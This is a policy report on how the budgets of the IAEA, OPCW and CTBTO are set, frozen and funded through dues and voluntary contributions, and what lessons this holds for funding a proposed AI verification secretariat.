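# Zero-growth budgets, unpaid dues and withheld contributions in verification organizations, and how an AI verification secretariat could be protected from them

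## How the IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO are paid for

In November 2026 the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, told her staff to pause operational work from 1 December. She did so because about €20 million of the year's dues, a quarter of the budget, was unpaid (TASS, *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, 2026). The pause may delay the destruction of banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

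The OPCW is one of three global organizations with a permanent staff for verifying arms agreements. The other two are in Vienna: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which deals with nuclear material, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors for nuclear tests. All three are funded mainly by yearly payments from governments, and in each, the United States and China are together responsible for more than two-fifths of the money. The same questions of who pays and when would arise for an *AI verification secretariat*, a proposed international staff that would check whether states keep agreed limits on AI development.

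### What the three bodies check

The IAEA accounts for nuclear material and inspects nuclear sites to detect any diversion to weapons. This work, called safeguards, covers some 180 countries and involves almost 3,000 in-field verification activities a year, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times by John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two IAEA heads. Verification takes up only 39% of the agency's operating budget, and the rest goes to nuclear power, safety, medicine, farming and administration.

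The OPCW has 193 member states. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of members' declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which ended in 2023, and they still inspect factories that handle chemicals with both civilian and military uses. In their budget decision, members approved 210 of these inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW also has a separate, costly mission in Syria. Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors and the Syrian authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons there, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

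The CTBTO does its work mostly with instruments. Its plan provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 300 of these are in operation. Seismometers detect shaking in the ground, underwater microphones detect sound in the sea, infrasound sensors detect sound in the air, and air samplers collect radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna processes the data and sends it to governments. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force.

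### From a draft budget to an inspection

The OPCW's Director-General drafts a budget for two calendar years at a time, starting with an even-numbered year. The Executive Council, a smaller group of members, examines the draft and sends it to the yearly conference of all members, which adopts it in late November. The IAEA has a similar process, in which the budget goes through its Board of Governors to its General Conference in September. The budget that members approve is called the *regular budget*. It covers one or two years, and members fund it mainly through compulsory payments.

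Much of the bargaining is over how much the budget should grow. Under *zero real growth*, the budget rises only with inflation, so it buys the same amount each year. Under *zero nominal growth*, it stays the same in money terms, so it buys less as prices rise. The IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026, but the members settled on zero nominal growth, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025).

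The members then divide the bill using a *scale of assessments*, a table of each member's percentage share. All three bodies derive theirs from the UN scale, which the General Assembly adopts for three years at a time, currently 2025 to 2027. The UN scale starts from national income and is meant to reflect each country's capacity to pay. The adjustments, listed on the page of the UN's *Committee on Contributions*, include relief for debt, a discount for countries with low income per head, a minimum share of 0.001%, a maximum of 0.01% for the least developed countries and a maximum of 22% for any country.

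The discount depends on how far a country's income per head falls below the average for all members. If it is half the average, the gap is 50%. The formula deducts 80% of that gap, or 40%, so only 60% of the country's income is counted. Other members pay the difference. The ceiling helps only the United States, whose share of world income exceeds 22%.

A member state's *assessed contribution*, or dues, is its percentage multiplied by the amount to be raised. The state is legally obliged to pay this sum each year towards the regular budget. In the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025), dues range from €800 for each of the 31 members at the floor, who together owe less than €25,000, to €17.6 million for the United States.

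The Directors General of the IAEA and the OPCW then bill each government by letter, and payment is due 30 days after the letter arrives or on 1 January, whichever is later. The IAEA bills in euros and dollars because it spends in both. Its bills for 2026 total €377.9 million and $61.1 million, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), and its budget tables add the two sums at a rate of one dollar to one euro. The agency also urges governments to say by 1 January when they intend to pay. It uses their answers to forecast its cash and bases the year's programme on that forecast.

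The organizations then depend on governments to pay. *Late payment* means dues paid in full but after the due date. *Arrears* are dues still unpaid after the year for which they were assessed. *Withholding* means deliberately refusing to pay all or part of the dues for a policy reason. All three first appear in the secretariat's accounts as unpaid dues, and in autumn the staff may not know which one they are facing. A government that pays in November may simply be following its own budget calendar, while one that withholds usually wants something changed. When the OPCW's members adopted the 2026 budget, 32 of the 193 were in arrears. A member that owes enough can lose its vote.

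A *working capital fund* is a reserve that an organization can spend from until dues arrive. The OPCW's members have set a target of €8 million to €9 million for theirs in 2026 and 2027. That would cover five to six weeks of the OPCW's spending, which is enough if several mid-sized contributors pay a month or two late, but not if the largest contributor doesn't pay.

The IAEA's operating budget for 2026 includes €324.1 million (74%) for salaries and benefits and €18.2 million (4%) for travel. An employer cannot shrink its payroll in a few weeks, so a sudden cash shortage tends to fall on small, flexible items such as travel. Without travel money, inspectors still receive full salaries but cannot carry out inspections.

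Under a rule of *surplus return*, budget money left unspent when the year's accounts close is credited back to members. At the OPCW, this "cash surplus" includes dues that arrive too late for the secretariat to spend, and members noted in their budget decision that late dues have historically made up most of such balances. The balance for 2023 was €3.4 million. Members made an exception and let the organization keep it, putting just over half into a fund for computer security and the protection of the headquarters, which demonstrators had broken into in 2021.

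### The sums for 2026

Governments also give *extrabudgetary funds*, which are voluntary payments outside the regular budget, on top of their assessed contributions. These funds often come with *earmarking*, a donor's condition that its money be spent only on a named purpose. Comparisons between the three bodies are easy to get wrong because some published totals include extrabudgetary funds and others do not.

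| Body | Regular budget, 2026 | Total resources, 2026 | US share of dues | China's share of dues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million, of which €439.0 million in dues | €758.9 million, of which €187.6 million still unfunded | 25% (base rate) | about 19.2% (base rate) |
| OPCW | €82.9 million, of which €80.0 million in dues | €82.9 million plus voluntary funds | 22% (€17.6 million) | 20.2% (€16.2 million) |
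| CTBTO | about $130 million (typical recent year) | regular budget plus voluntary funds | about 22% | about 20% |

About a quarter of the IAEA's total of €758.9 million had no funding when the secretariat published it in July 2025. This €187.6 million is for activities that the agency lists as "unfunded" and for which it hopes to find donors. The rest consists of the regular budget and €129.1 million for technical cooperation (projects in developing countries, which members fund separately). The unfunded share was similar for verification alone, at €51.3 million of the €223.7 million in planned work.

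The OPCW's figure needs a smaller correction because it includes €2.2 million for two special funds, one for security and one for Syria. The CTBTO's figures are rounded.

Carlson and Tilemann put the combined American and Chinese share of the IAEA's budget at 45%, and the base rates in the table add up to 44.2%. At both the OPCW and the IAEA, the two countries' dues exceed the cost of the whole verification programme. At the OPCW, their dues are €33.8 million, compared with the €33.2 million that members set aside for verification costs. At the IAEA, their dues are €194 million at the base rates, compared with €172 million for safeguards.

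### How each body adapts the UN scale

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can simply copy the UN percentages, because its membership differs from that of the UN and the shares would not add up to 100. The OPCW's 193 members have UN percentages that sum to 99.213. A few UN members, Egypt and Israel among them, have not joined the chemical weapons treaty, and someone has to cover their 0.787 points. The OPCW leaves the United States at the ceiling of 22% and the 31 smallest payers at the floor. All the others have their UN percentage multiplied by the same number:

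(100 − 22 − 0.031) ÷ (99.213 − 22 − 0.031) = 77.969 ÷ 77.182 ≈ 1.0102

This adjustment raises China's share from 20.004% to 20.208%, which costs it about €163,000 a year. The sum is small, but it means that when a state stays outside the treaty, the members in the middle of the scale cover its share rather than the largest payer.

The same kind of calculation has the opposite effect at the IAEA, because the agency sets the rate of its largest contributor, the United States, at 25% rather than 22% and so has less to collect from other members. Its multiplier for 2026 is 74.979 ÷ 77.944, or about 0.962, which lowers China's rate from 20.004% to about 19.24%. The three extra percentage points add about €13 million a year to the US contribution.

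The results are only *base rates*, because the IAEA has a second step that the OPCW lacks. It splits the dues into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else. Every member pays its base rate on the second part. On the safeguards part, the agency has long shielded its poorer members, who pay only a fraction of their base rate while richer members make up the difference. The usual justification is that poorer members gain less from inspections of other countries' reactors than from the medical and farming programmes.

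The General Conference has been phasing this relief out since 2006, at a different speed for each of four categories of members. The first three categories now pay in full. Members in the fourth pay 88% of their base rate in 2026, and their 25-year phase-out, which began in 2008, should end in 2032. A member in this category with a base rate of 0.01% owes €26,655 towards the general part and €15,173 towards safeguards, about €2,070 less than the €17,242 it would owe for safeguards at the full rate.

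The agency still classes 122 of its 180 members as shielded, but they now receive little relief. Another 26 members, most of which joined after the phase-out began, pay the base rate. The remaining 32 pay the rest of the safeguards costs, so the actual American share is slightly above 25%. When the last relief ends, members will share the cost of inspections in the same proportions as the agency's other costs.

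The CTBTO also adjusts the UN scale for its membership. The 1996 test-ban treaty has not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. The organization in Vienna is therefore legally a preparatory commission, which the signatories set up by resolution in 1996 and agreed to fund on the adjusted scale. Governments that have signed the treaty owe dues whether or not they have ratified it.

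This arrangement has funded the construction and operation of a worldwide network for almost three decades, so steady funding evidently does not require a treaty in force. But over two-fifths of the dues come from two states that have not ratified the treaty, and their payments are based on a resolution that no legislature had to approve.

### The example budget

*The example budget* belongs to an invented organization that spends €200 million a year. It leaves out the two currencies, special funds and several categories of payer that complicate the arithmetic of real budgets. State A owes 25%, or €50 million, and State B owes 20%, or €40 million. The others owe the remaining 55%, or €110 million, and pay it on 1 January. The shares of States A and B are roughly those of the United States and China at the IAEA, and the total budget is a little larger than that of the IAEA's safeguards programme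 alone.

If it spends evenly through the year, it needs about €16.7 million a month. State A's dues then cover three months of work, state B's cover two months and twelve days, and the other members' dues together cover a little over six and a half months.

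## What zero-growth budgets do to verification work

All three verification bodies have zero-nominal-growth budgets for 2026 and 2027. How much work they have to leave undone as a result depends on how fast prices and their workloads grow.

### The arithmetic of a freeze

If prices rise at a steady rate, the purchasing power of a frozen budget after *n* years is:

budget ÷ (1 + inflation)^n

Suppose members freeze the example budget for ten years while inflation runs at 3%:

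€200 million ÷ 1.03^10 = €200 million ÷ 1.344 ≈ €149 million

In the tenth year the organization still receives €200 million, but the money buys only what €149 million bought at the start. Over the ten years, the organization loses €294 million in purchasing power at starting prices, or almost a year and a half of work, compared with a budget that kept pace with inflation.

Zero real growth prevents this loss, but funding per facility still falls if the workload grows. Suppose an organization starts with 1,000 facilities to check and €200,000 for each. If the number of facilities rises by 3% a year, there are 1,344 after ten years, and a budget that exactly matches inflation provides about €149,000 for each in starting-year prices. Under zero nominal growth, inflation reduces that to about €111,000.

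| Years | Per facility, zero real growth | Per facility, zero nominal growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| 2 | €188,500 | €177,700 |
| 5 | €172,500 | €148,800 |
| 10 | €148,800 | €110,700 |

(Starting prices, with inflation and workload both growing by 3% a year.)

Zero real growth is much harsher when the workload grows faster. If an AI verification secretariat had to check 10% more sites every year, its funding per site would fall to 39% of the original level in real terms after ten years, even if its budget kept pace with inflation.

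A freeze affects real organizations sooner than these averages suggest, because they spend most of their money on pay. If the example organization spent 74% of its budget on staff, as the IAEA does, it would start with €148 million for pay and €52 million for everything else. If pay then rose by 3% a year and the organization kept all its staff, after two years it would have €43 million left for travel, equipment and other costs, which would buy 22% less than the original €52 million did. After ten years, pay would take up €199 million of the €200 million. Managers would cut posts long before that, so a long freeze becomes a staff cut even if members never vote for one.

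Ending the freeze does not restore the purchasing power already lost. If members switch to zero real growth in the eleventh year, they preserve the purchasing power of €149 million. Returning to the original level would take a 34% increase, which is hard to justify to a finance ministry used to paying the same amount every year.

The result also depends on how members measure inflation. The IAEA has an agreed method for its *price adjustment*, the percentage by which a zero-real-growth budget rises. *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024) puts the adjustment at 2.2%, made up of a 2.1% long-term forecast for euro-area consumer price inflation, taken from a European Central Bank survey, and a correction of 0.1 percentage points. The adjustment added €9.5 million and brought the regular budget to €442.1 million.

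A forecast of household prices can miss costs that fall on one organization. The IAEA expected to pay about €4.8 million more a year for energy at its laboratories and headquarters, equal to 1.1% of its regular budget. The Director General decided to cover this through savings in every programme, so the agency had to absorb part of its rising costs even though its budget officially kept pace with inflation.

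### The Geneva Group

The zero-growth rules began as an attempt to control costs across the UN system. UN organizations were gaining members quickly in the 1960s, and the governments that paid most of the bills wanted to limit the expense. In 1964 they formed the *Geneva Group*, an informal club for countries that each contribute more than 1% of the budgets. *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, a study of the IAEA's finances by the former Australian diplomat Trevor Findlay (2016), lists 17 members, including the United States, Japan, Germany, Russia, Mexico and Turkey. The United States and Britain are permanent chairs. China was not on the list, although it is now the second-largest contributor to all three verification bodies.

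The group's members coordinate their statements at IAEA meetings but don't speak as a bloc, and they sometimes lobby the secretariat or other governments together. In the 1980s, Western governments persuaded the UN system to adopt zero real growth, and the IAEA has worked under it in most years since 1985. In a Korea Times column, Carlson and Tilemann describe a later shift to zero nominal growth and object that the group applied its policy to every organization regardless of role or importance.

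Members have sometimes disagreed about what the policy means. Findlay reports that the United States has long suggested counting as "real growth" only spending beyond what the IAEA needs for its legal obligations, especially safeguards. On that reading, more compulsory inspections would justify a larger budget. Canada, Japan and others wanted to allow increases only for inflation. A 1999 agreement in the US Congress called for zero nominal growth in the UN as a whole but exempted the IAEA.

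Domestic politics also shapes these positions. Depending on the country, the money for the IAEA may come from the foreign ministry, the energy department, the aid budget or several competing ministries. An official who asks for more money for the agency has to take it from something else.

### The IAEA's budget since 2003

The largest exception to the freeze came in 2003, when members agreed, with the support of George W. Bush's administration, to raise the IAEA's regular budget by 10% in steps from 2004 to 2007. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, asked for another 22% for 2008–2009. The Board of Governors refused to approve even 4.6% for 2008, and ElBaradei warned that the agency's safeguards work was eroding.

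In 2008 the Commission of Eminent Persons, a panel on the agency's future, agreed with him and called for the regular budget to grow by about €50 million a year in real terms for several years. An international commission on nuclear disarmament, led by Australia and Japan, endorsed the call in 2009. Findlay points out that the 2008 panel had not checked the agency's estimate of its needs, although it recommended a detailed review.

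Members never approved anything on that scale. An increase of €50 million would have been about 14% of the 2016 budget, whereas the real growth they approved for 2010, 2011 and 2012 totaled less than 6%.

| Budget year | Increase that the secretariat proposed | Increase that members approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22% (for 2008–2009) | 2.8%, for prices only |
| 2010 | 11% | 5.4%, half of it for prices |
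| 2011 | 11% | 3%, including 1 point for prices |
| 2012 | just over 5% | 2.1%, including 1.1 points for prices |
| 2016 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2%, for prices only | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 3.8%, for prices only | 0% |

The gap between proposal and outcome narrowed mainly because the secretariat asked for less. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, repeated the request for 11% during the global financial crisis. It went badly, and he was more cautious afterwards. In 2013 the United States, facing automatic spending cuts at home, refused for months to accept even an adjustment for inflation. By 2016 the proposal and the outcome were only 0.2 points apart, probably because the proposal reflected what the secretariat thought members would accept more than what the agency needed.

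The agency's regular budget rose from €359.3 million in 2016 to €442.1 million in 2025, an average of 2.3% a year. Inflation surged during that period, and when members revised the 2023 budget in response, they compensated the agency for only part of it.

For 2026 and 2027 they dropped the price adjustment altogether. The agreed method would have added 3.8% a year, raising the budget to €458.9 million in 2026 and €476.3 million in 2027. Instead it stays at €442.1 million. The shortfall is €16.8 million in the first year and €34.2 million in the second, which add up to the €51.0 million reduction the IAEA reports for the two years. If costs rise as the method assumes, the 2027 budget will buy 7% less than the 2025 budget did.

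The verification programme receives €171.4 million a year from 2025 to 2027. On the same assumption, that sum will buy in 2027 what €159 million bought in 2025. The difference of about €12 million is close to what the agency spent on all its verification work in Iran in 2014.

The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries whose statements also cover China, protested in May 2026 that a second year without an adjustment amounted to another 3.8% cut. It insisted that the freeze must not become a precedent against the agreed method. Its members care more about technical cooperation than inspections, and want more money for it and funding targets that move in step with the regular budget. Any increase for safeguards therefore tends to bring a demand for a matching increase elsewhere, which makes the total harder for the large contributors to accept. According to Findlay, competing priorities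 tend to cancel each other out, leaving a budget with something for everyone and little change.

### More material to check

The workload has meanwhile grown faster than in the example. Findlay cites an estimate by the US National Nuclear Security Administration that, over about 25 years, the number of facilities under safeguards more than tripled and the amount of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons, grew sixfold. That is growth of about 4.5% and 7.4% a year, respectively. The IAEA said in 2025 that it was safeguarding more material and more facilities than ever before. It expects rapid growth if countries keep their pledges to triple nuclear power capacity.

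The number of facilities and the kilograms of nuclear material are imperfect measures of inspectors' work. A second tonne of plutonium in a store that inspectors already visit does not double their job, and a remote camera can replace some visits. Findlay reports that the number of inspectors stayed at around 250 for several years before 2016, partly because of new technology and partly because of tight budgets, while the number of analysts increased. Carlson and Tilemann give a figure of 800 inspectors for 2026. The agency does not regularly publish the number, so the two figures may not count the same staff, and they do not show that inspector numbers have stayed flat since 2016.

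The secretariat had hoped that new methods would reduce its costs. Under a system called *integrated safeguards*, it inspects less intensively in countries that have accepted stronger inspection powers and that it has found to be complying. But when the agency's external auditor examined the system in 2011, the secretariat could not quantify the savings. A 2010 study for the US Department of Energy concluded that the cost of additional analysts and training would probably exceed the savings from fewer inspections. A second study projected costs to 2030 and found that the safeguards department's duties would quickly outgrow its resources without a significantly larger budget.

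Other work arrives without warning. The yearly cost of verification in Iran rose from €3.1 million in 2009 to €12.5 million in 2014. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, about 200 agency staff left their normal tasks to help with the response. *Sustaining the Nuclear Watchdog with a Grand Budgetary Bargain* (Findlay, 2016) reports that the Fukushima response used up all the uncommitted money in the 2012 safety and security budget, and the agency had to transfer funds from other programmes. A budget with room for growth can cover such costs, but under a freeze the agency has to take the money from planned work or ask donors for help.

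Some of the damage takes many years to appear. When money is short, an organization can postpone a laboratory repair more easily than it can dismiss an inspector. By the time members agreed to renew the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, the buildings no longer met the agency's own safety and security recommendations. The agency also put off computer upgrades and spent about 0.6% of its budget on staff training, while many other UN organizations spent around 1%.

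Its investment budget is still small. Members' dues provided €8.0 million for major investments in 2016 but €6.0 million in 2026, a fall of a quarter, while the total regular budget grew by 23%. Unspent money from earlier years fills some of the gap. In 2025 it added €2.1 million to the €6.3 million from dues. The agency lists another €28.2 million of unfunded investments planned for 2026.

The Seibersdorf case also supports the contributors in one respect. The secretariat showed diplomats and politicians the old buildings, prepared reasonable cost estimates and asked for a specific sum. Members responded, and the agency completed the new nuclear material laboratory on time and within budget. Findlay concludes that making a specific, well-documented request works much better than calling for a general increase.

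### Fewer chemical industry inspections

The OPCW's 2026 budget cuts industry inspections to 210, which is 13% below the 241 that the organization carried out each year before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its members decided in 2023 to keep the number at 241, and they plan to reverse the cut in 2027.

India objected to the cut. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, its statement from the budget negotiations, it argued that 241 inspections would still fit within zero nominal growth. In its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, it added that 241 inspections in 2027 would restore the old level and should not count as an increase. It asked the secretariat to look for savings in administration instead.

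The budget figures suggest that India's proposal was affordable. The verification budget rises by €0.96 million in 2027, when the 31 missing inspections return. That increase also has to cover pay rises and other changes, so it is only a rough guide to what the inspections cost. If all of it went to the 31 inspections, they would cost about €31,000 each, or 1.2% of the annual budget in total. The OPCW could have paid for them by saving 2% in its other main budget chapter, which covers international cooperation, administration and other costs. It seems that the freeze required a cut somewhere, but the members and the secretariat chose to cut inspections.

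The cut follows a decade of slow budget growth. Findlay puts the OPCW's 2015 budget at slightly more than €69 million. The 2026 budget, excluding the special funds, is €80.7 million, an increase of 1.4% a year. If prices had risen by only 2% a year, the OPCW would have needed about €86 million to buy as much as it did in 2015. Part of this decline in purchasing power is reasonable, because the OPCW no longer has to supervise the destruction of large declared stockpiles. But industry inspections are permanent work, and the end of the stockpiles did not reduce the number of factories.

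Members also expect to keep their 2027 dues at the 2026 level. Under the OPCW budget decision, the cash surplus from 2024 could cover the small increase planned for 2027. India had suggested holding that surplus in reserve for the 241 inspections, in case a budget review in 2026 left too little for them, but any money members use to reduce their dues will no longer be available as a reserve.

### Upkeep of the test-ban network

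The CTBTO's verification work depends on instruments that run continuously, so it cannot save money during a budget freeze by visiting fewer places. Instead, it can postpone replacing sensors, power supplies and communications equipment, and for a while the network will appear to work as well as before. Engineers call this backlog *technical debt*. The risk of breakdowns rises as it grows, and a failed station leaves a gap in coverage until someone repairs it.

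The CTBTO's Advisory Group, which advises the organization's members on money and administration, has raised the concern that zero nominal growth in 2026–2027 would harm the CTBTO's work, especially the upkeep of its monitoring stations. The *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026) endorsed this concern and also mentioned the growing technical debt and the resulting risks to the network's performance.

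The CTBTO's members adopted a strategy for 2026–2029, but according to the same statement, the Advisory Group doubts that the secretariat can make enough progress on its goals with the budget they approved. The group has recommended that the secretariat prepare options for adjusting its plans.

The CTBTO's budget has grown little since 2015. Findlay puts it at $126.3 million that year, and in a typical recent year it has been about $130 million. The comparison is imprecise because the organization uses both dollars and euros and exchange rates change. But with inflation of 2% a year, maintaining the network at the same standard would have taken about $157 million by 2026, and the organization was still adding stations during this period. No one has published a count of the station failures caused by the freeze, and the evidence so far shows rising risk rather than a measured loss of detection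 ability.

### The case for restraint

The large contributors have good reasons to limit budgets. Members that pay very little can vote for programmes at other countries' expense. At the OPCW, each of the 31 members that pay the minimum has the same vote as the United States. A secretariat also has little reason to end existing programmes if members will fund new ones on top, whereas under a fixed ceiling it has to choose between them.

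Findlay found evidence that this pressure worked at the IAEA. Canada used zero real growth to argue for results-based budgeting, which the agency adopted. Under Amano, each department had to cut its budget by 5% and then compete for the freed money, a method inspired by Japanese budgeting. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews management across the UN system, concluded that zero real growth had encouraged efficiency and reform. In 2006 the White House budget office gave the agency a perfect rating for value for money.

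Members also had grounds to distrust the secretariat's budget requests. They complained for years that it did not explain how it arrived at them or support them with convincing evidence. In a 2012 study, a US government laboratory called zero real growth unsustainable for the IAEA but still declined to recommend a larger regular budget until the agency had completed its reforms.

The IAEA's documented savings are real but much smaller than the cost of a freeze. For its 2022–2023 budget, it identified savings of €10.7 million a year, mainly in staff and travel. It found about €6.8 million more for 2024–2025 and €4.4 million for 2026–2027. Over the first two of these periods, it abolished 57.5 full-time posts and created 10.1 new ones. Most of the 2024–2025 savings came from merging administrative functions and automating paperwork, the kinds of savings a budget ceiling is supposed to encourage.

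Under zero nominal growth in 2026–2027, the IAEA loses €51.0 million in price adjustments. Its €4.4 million in new savings covers less than a tenth of that, and saving the same amount in both years would cover only about a sixth. If inflation is 3% and the workload grows by 3%, an organization must become about 6% more productive every year to maintain its level of work. The IAEA's documented savings in each two-year period amount to between 1% and 2.5% of one year's budget.

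These figures come from the secretariat, which may overstate its efficiency or overlook improvements that do not show up as savings. The fall in savings from €10.7 million to €4.4 million could mean that the easy savings are gone, or that managers have stopped looking hard. In May 2026 the Group of 77 asked for more information about the savings and their effects, and noted that seven of the eight internal audits in 2025 had found some need for improvement. But to close a gap of this size, the secretariat would have to eliminate a very large amount of hidden inefficiency, and find more every year to keep up with inflation.

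Findlay's main criticism is that a uniform limit does not make an organization choose well. The organization can cut a little from everything without changing its priorities, which he believes happened at the IAEA. The OPCW's cut to inspections raises a related doubt, since inspections are central to its mandate.

Contributors also argue for equal treatment across the UN system, because if one organization gets an exemption, the others will demand one. The pressure for cuts is system-wide. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the UN's own budget abolishes 2,900 posts and that the United States praised it as "leaner and better prioritized". But the same percentage cut affects organizations differently. One that mainly holds meetings or publishes reports can produce fewer of them, while the IAEA has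 legal duties to inspect, and those duties grow with the nuclear industry. The IAEA's 1999 exemption shows that governments can treat organizations differently when they want to.

European governments now accept much of this criticism but still support the freeze. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), they told the IAEA's budget committee that repeated zero nominal growth budgets meant real cuts and would not be sustainable. They expected safeguards to need more money as the amount of nuclear material grew, but supported the 2027 budget to preserve consensus. Seven of the 17 Geneva Group members that Findlay lists are in the EU. When members insist on consensus, the countries that want the lowest figure have the most influence, even if most of the others think it is too low.

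## Voluntary and earmarked funds

According to Carlson and Tilemann's column in The Korea Times, some governments pressed for smaller budgets regardless of the real costs, then made voluntary payments for programmes they considered vital. They name the United States as a long-standing major donor to the IAEA and China as a newer one. Donors usually decide in advance what their money is for, so it is of little help when the rest of the organization runs out of cash.

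### From offer to final report

The process starts when a secretariat shows donors what it cannot afford, or when a government proposes its own project. The two sides then agree on the purpose of the money, how long it should last and what the secretariat must report. The purpose can be narrow. In September 2025 Spain gave the OPCW €75,000 for a single project to train countries in Latin America and the Caribbean to handle chemical emergencies, according to *Spain Contributes to OPCW's CHEMEX-LATAM Project* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Germany gave €1 million, half for African laboratories and half for training inspectors and other staff for investigations and other non-routine missions (OPCW, 2021).

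The head of the secretariat normally accepts the gift by signing an agreement with the donor's ambassador. Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW describes one such signing, for €2 million, on 15 December 2025. Members do not vote on each gift. Under the UN's financial rules, the Secretary-General may accept money whose purpose fits the UN's aims, but needs the General Assembly's consent if the gift would create extra costs for the UN.

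The money then goes into a *trust fund*, an account that the secretariat keeps separate from the regular budget and may use only for the agreed purpose. By July 2024 Germany had given more than €12.5 million to eight OPCW trust funds, according to the OPCW (2024). UN organizations usually charge donors for overheads such as accounting and recruitment, often 7% to 13% of the project's cost. If the charge is too low, other members subsidize the project through their dues. For example, if the example organization receives €1 million for inspections and €80,000 for overheads, but the overheads cost €120,000, the regular budget has to cover the remaining €40,000.

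When the grant ends, the secretariat reports to the donor on spending and results. It usually returns any leftover money or asks the donor for permission to use it elsewhere. Staff paid from the grant lose their posts unless new money arrives. The equipment remains, and the organization needs a budget to maintain it.

Governments can also contribute equipment, people or services. The CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) lists examples from that year. France's atomic energy commission lent a detector for radioactive xenon, a gas that a nuclear explosion can release. The detector is in a training centre, so the monitoring network would keep running if France took it back. Australia, France, South Korea and Russia provided junior officers or *cost-free experts*, specialists a government pays and lends to the secretariat. The secretariat still has to supervise them, and may lose their knowledge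 when they go home.

A government can also provide free analysis. IAEA inspectors wipe dust from surfaces in nuclear facilities and send some of the samples to a network of national laboratories, where traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal undeclared work. When a government covers its laboratory's costs, the agency gets the results without buying the instruments or hiring the specialists.

### Nuclear security, safeguards and Iran

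The IAEA is seeking €159.4 million from donors for its operations in 2026, equal to 37% of its operational regular budget. It is also seeking €28.2 million from them for major investments, which is 82% of the total planned for those investments, and expects €35.0 million in extrabudgetary contributions to technical cooperation. The three sums total €222.6 million, about half the size of the regular budget. The agency only hopes to receive most of this money, and may get less.

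The IAEA's nuclear security work, which helps countries protect nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage, relies heavily on voluntary contributions. The agency set up a voluntary Nuclear Security Fund in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many developing countries have tended to see security as each state's own responsibility, and have not wanted it to compete with technical cooperation for money. The regular budget for 2026 provides €42.8 million for nuclear safety and security combined, about a tenth of the operational total. In May 2026 the European Union told the agency's budget committee that nuclear security was still "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding".

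For safeguards, much of the help comes through *member state support programmes*. The United States started the first in 1977, and more than 20 governments and the European Commission have since set up their own. The secretariat describes something it needs, such as a better camera or a new way to analyse samples, and a government pays its own laboratories or companies to develop it. Inspectors get technology that the agency could not afford to develop alone, and donors get a say in which tools inspectors use. The cost may never appear in the agency's accounts, so totals of cash gifts understate how much the agency relies on a few technically advanced members.

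Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA took on the large new task of checking that Iran kept to them. In August 2015 the IAEA's Director General estimated that this would cost €9.2 million a year, about 2.6% of the agency's 2016 regular budget. Voluntary contributions paid for the work at first, and the regular budget later covered roughly half the cost.

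This mixture suited an agreement that might not last. Iran stopped allowing the additional monitoring in 2021, and the bombing of its facilities in June 2025 forced inspectors to leave the country, although they still inspect the Bushehr power plant. If members had put the whole cost into the regular budget in 2015, they would have had to decide what to do with the money when the work shrank. But donor funding made the monitoring depend on governments that also had a political stake in whether the deal survived.

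### The OPCW's work in Syria

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, but its first weapons declaration was incomplete. The OPCW secretariat has worked on the gaps since 2014, first through a Declaration Assessment Team and since June 2025 through an Office of Special Missions, according to the OPCW (2026). The work expanded when the Assad government fell and inspectors could search for hidden weapons with the new authorities' help.

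Much of the additional money has come through the Trust Fund for Syria Missions. By November 2025 the UK had committed £2.8 million over about a year, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. The later gifts include:

| Donor | Date | Amount for the Syria missions |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | December 2025 | €2.0 million |
| Italy | around the end of 2025 | €385,000 |
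| United Kingdom | September 2026 | €585,000 |
| Denmark | November 2026 | more than €800,000 |
| Spain | November 2026 | €300,000 |
| Germany | November 2026 | €1.4 million |

The OPCW's *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons* page lists the German and Italian gifts from 2025 in its news section. Denmark took its contribution from a national fund for peace and stabilization, according to Arab News' *Denmark commits over $895,000 to disarm Syria's chemical weapons program*.

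The gifts in the table total about €5.5 million, of which Germany gave €3.4 million, or 62%. The United States owes the largest share of OPCW dues, at 22%. Voluntary funding can therefore depend more on one government than the regular budget does, and Germany has no legal obligation to give again.

Members took a step towards more stable funding when they included a Syria Special Fund in the proposed budget for 2026 and 2027. Unlike the trust fund, it is part of the budget that all members adopt. One delegation's statement to the yearly conference, *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, noted that the budget included such a fund for the first time and said it demonstrated members' "collective commitment". The Syria fund and a separate security fund together receive only €2.2 million in 2026, so voluntary contributions remain essential.

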